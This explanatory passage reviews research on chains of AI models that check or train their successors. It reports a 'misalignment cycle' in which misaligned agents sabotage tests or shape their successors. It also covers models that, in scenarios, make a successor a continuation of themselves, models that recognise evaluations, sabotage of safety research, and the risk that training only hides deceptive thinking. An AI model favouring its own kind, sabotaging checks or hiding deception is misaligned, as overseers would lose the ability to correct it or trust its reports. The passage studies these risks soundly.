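A careless checker does little lasting harm, because most of the candidates it passes are trustworthy and will check properly in turn. A partisan checker corrupts every later step in the chain. This partly answers the question that Leike and colleagues left open, since honest mistakes need not accumulate but deliberate favouritism does. The product formula matches the partisan case, because one failed step there ruins the whole chain.

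Pistillo and colleagues call the partisan case a "misalignment cycle", in which misaligned agents influence the training of their successors or sabotage the tests meant to expose them. Each generation inherits the misalignment and is more capable than the last. They present this as a risk that no one has observed in full. They also report that AI agents at the leading companies already produce test environments for new models and summarise the results. At Anthropic, monitoring models flag about 100,000 transcripts a week and people review about 50 of those, which Pistillo and colleagues estimate is at most about one in a million of all transcripts. People still make the major decisions, such as whether to release a model.

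*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) offers some evidence about whether a model would favour its own kind. The researchers gave models scenarios in which they were in charge of a successor. The base models handed the successor over to the human operator in 96% of cases and made it a continuation of themselves in 4%. Variants trained to identify with their model family, with a goal or with a set of preferences made the successor their own continuation in 48%, 44% and 43% of cases respectively. So the base models mostly behaved as such a chain requires, but a fairly mild change in how a model thinks of itself was enough to change that. Answers to scenarios may not match what a model would do with real control over a successor's training.

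### The argument for small steps

The best reply to the objection relies on keeping each step small. In the comments on *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, its author gives an imaginary example. Developers build a model that faithfully imitates Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on the dangers of AI, doing three months of work. Copies of that model build and test an imitation that can do six months of work. That one builds a twelve-month version, and so on until the imitations can do decades of work.

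Yudkowsky objected that developers can only train a model to do what they can verify. In his view, if they can't tell good arguments about AI safety from bad ones, training will produce a model that exploits the flaws in their judgement, much as generators learn to exploit a weak judge.

According to the reply, no checker in the chain has to judge anything far beyond its own ability. The three-month imitation only has to decide whether a six-month one is competent and honest. If the successor behaves well in tests that closely resemble its real job, the main reason to expect a sudden change is that it was pretending, so the checker can concentrate on detecting pretence. It could also create several different successors, which would probably fail in different ways and could notice each other's faults.

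The author concedes that people at the bottom of the chain could not stop the models at the top from doing harm. Trust passes up the chain, with each model earning it from the one before. The author also doesn't know whether the imitations would manage to correct their errors, and agrees that the main problem for people is making sure the first model isn't pretending.

Other commenters doubted that small steps are always available. Some work can't be divided, so ten researchers with three months each may not be able to do, or properly check, what one could do in six. Another asked what developers should do when they catch a model planning to deceive them, since training it not to show such thoughts may only teach it to hide them. One answer was to use the detector only to reject models, and then train a new model by a different method. Like other checkers kept out of training, the detector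 would still become less reliable if developers used it too often to choose between models.

The reply makes each check narrower and easier to define, which improves on asking people to judge a model far more capable than they are. It still needs a reliable way to detect pretence, especially at the first check, because every later check depends on it.

Developers can also test a model in the role it will have. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, had models act as research assistants in a simulated AI company and looked for attempts to sabotage safety research. This is much closer to checking a successor than a general test of honesty is. However, a model may recognise the test. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that a more realistic simulation removed most of the clues in the surroundings, but when asked, models could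 still reliably identify the tests by the kind of task they contained.

### Experiments with more than one step

In most experiments with real chains, each model teaches the next. A weaker model labels data, a stronger one learns from the labels, and the stronger one then labels data for the next model. Researchers were already using a single intermediate model in 2025, when *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* included this as a comparison method, with a 3-billion-parameter model between a teacher of 1 billion and a student of 8 billion.

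Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, built a longer chain, from a model with 0.6 billion parameters up to one with 14 billion. The task was to find the best move in chess puzzles. Each step went as follows:

1. The teacher proposes moves for puzzles without answers.
2. A small separate network reads the teacher's internal activity and estimates how likely each move is to be right.
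3. A larger model trains on the moves with the highest estimates.
4. That model becomes the next teacher.

The smallest model solved only 6.9% of the test puzzles, yet about 95% of its moves that passed the filter matched the official answers. The filter had mostly selected the easier puzzles.

| How the largest model learned | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Directly from the smallest model, unfiltered | 38.1% |
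| Through the chain, unfiltered | 39.1% |
| Directly from the smallest model, filtered | 44.1% |
| Directly from the 8-billion-parameter model, filtered | 46.1% |
| Through the chain, filtered | 48.2% |
| From the same number of official answers | 40.0% |

The chain added 1 point without the filter and 4 with it, so intermediate steps helped much more when the filter removed errors at each one. The chain also beat training on official answers, mainly because the filter chose more useful puzzles. When the researchers kept the puzzles the filter had chosen from the smallest model but replaced that model's moves with the official ones, the score was 43.6%, almost the same as before.

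This is the best evidence so far that errors need not build up along a chain, but the filter had learned from puzzles with known answers, so each step relied on correct answers from outside the chain. Chess puzzles are a narrow task, and none of the models had any reason to deceive its teacher. The benefit may also be smaller when the models are alike, since Goel and colleagues found that strong models gained more from a weak teacher's labels on tasks where the two were less similar.

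*The Last Remote Sensing Model Built by Humans* (2026) describes a chain of eight generations, run by an AI agent that was mapping land from aerial and satellite images. The agent had only six labelled images. Its best model labelled 4,194 more, a student model learned from these, and the highest-scoring version so far became the next teacher. The score, which measures how well the predicted areas overlap with the true ones, rose in every generation, from 56.7 to 61.9 out of 100. A sealed program that the agent couldn't alter did all the scoring, so no teacher ever became the checker.

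A chain can also pass on traits that nobody intended. In subliminal transfer, a model picks up a trait from another model's output that seems unrelated to it. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed one harmless trait through ten generations, each of which learned from the one before. A probe for the trait gave a much lower reading after the first step. The reading then fell slowly, and in the tenth generation it was still 57.5% of the original teacher's. Extending the curve gives 45% after a hundred generations, but ten generations are too few to show whether the trait would eventually disappear. Every generation started from a copy of the same base model, so the effect may not carry over to a chain of different models.

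None of these experiments had a model that had passed a check try to catch a deceptive successor. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of self-improving systems, calls for studies that track how well review and control work from one generation to the next. One such study could place an untrustworthy model in the chain and test whether later checkers recover from its faults or pass them on.
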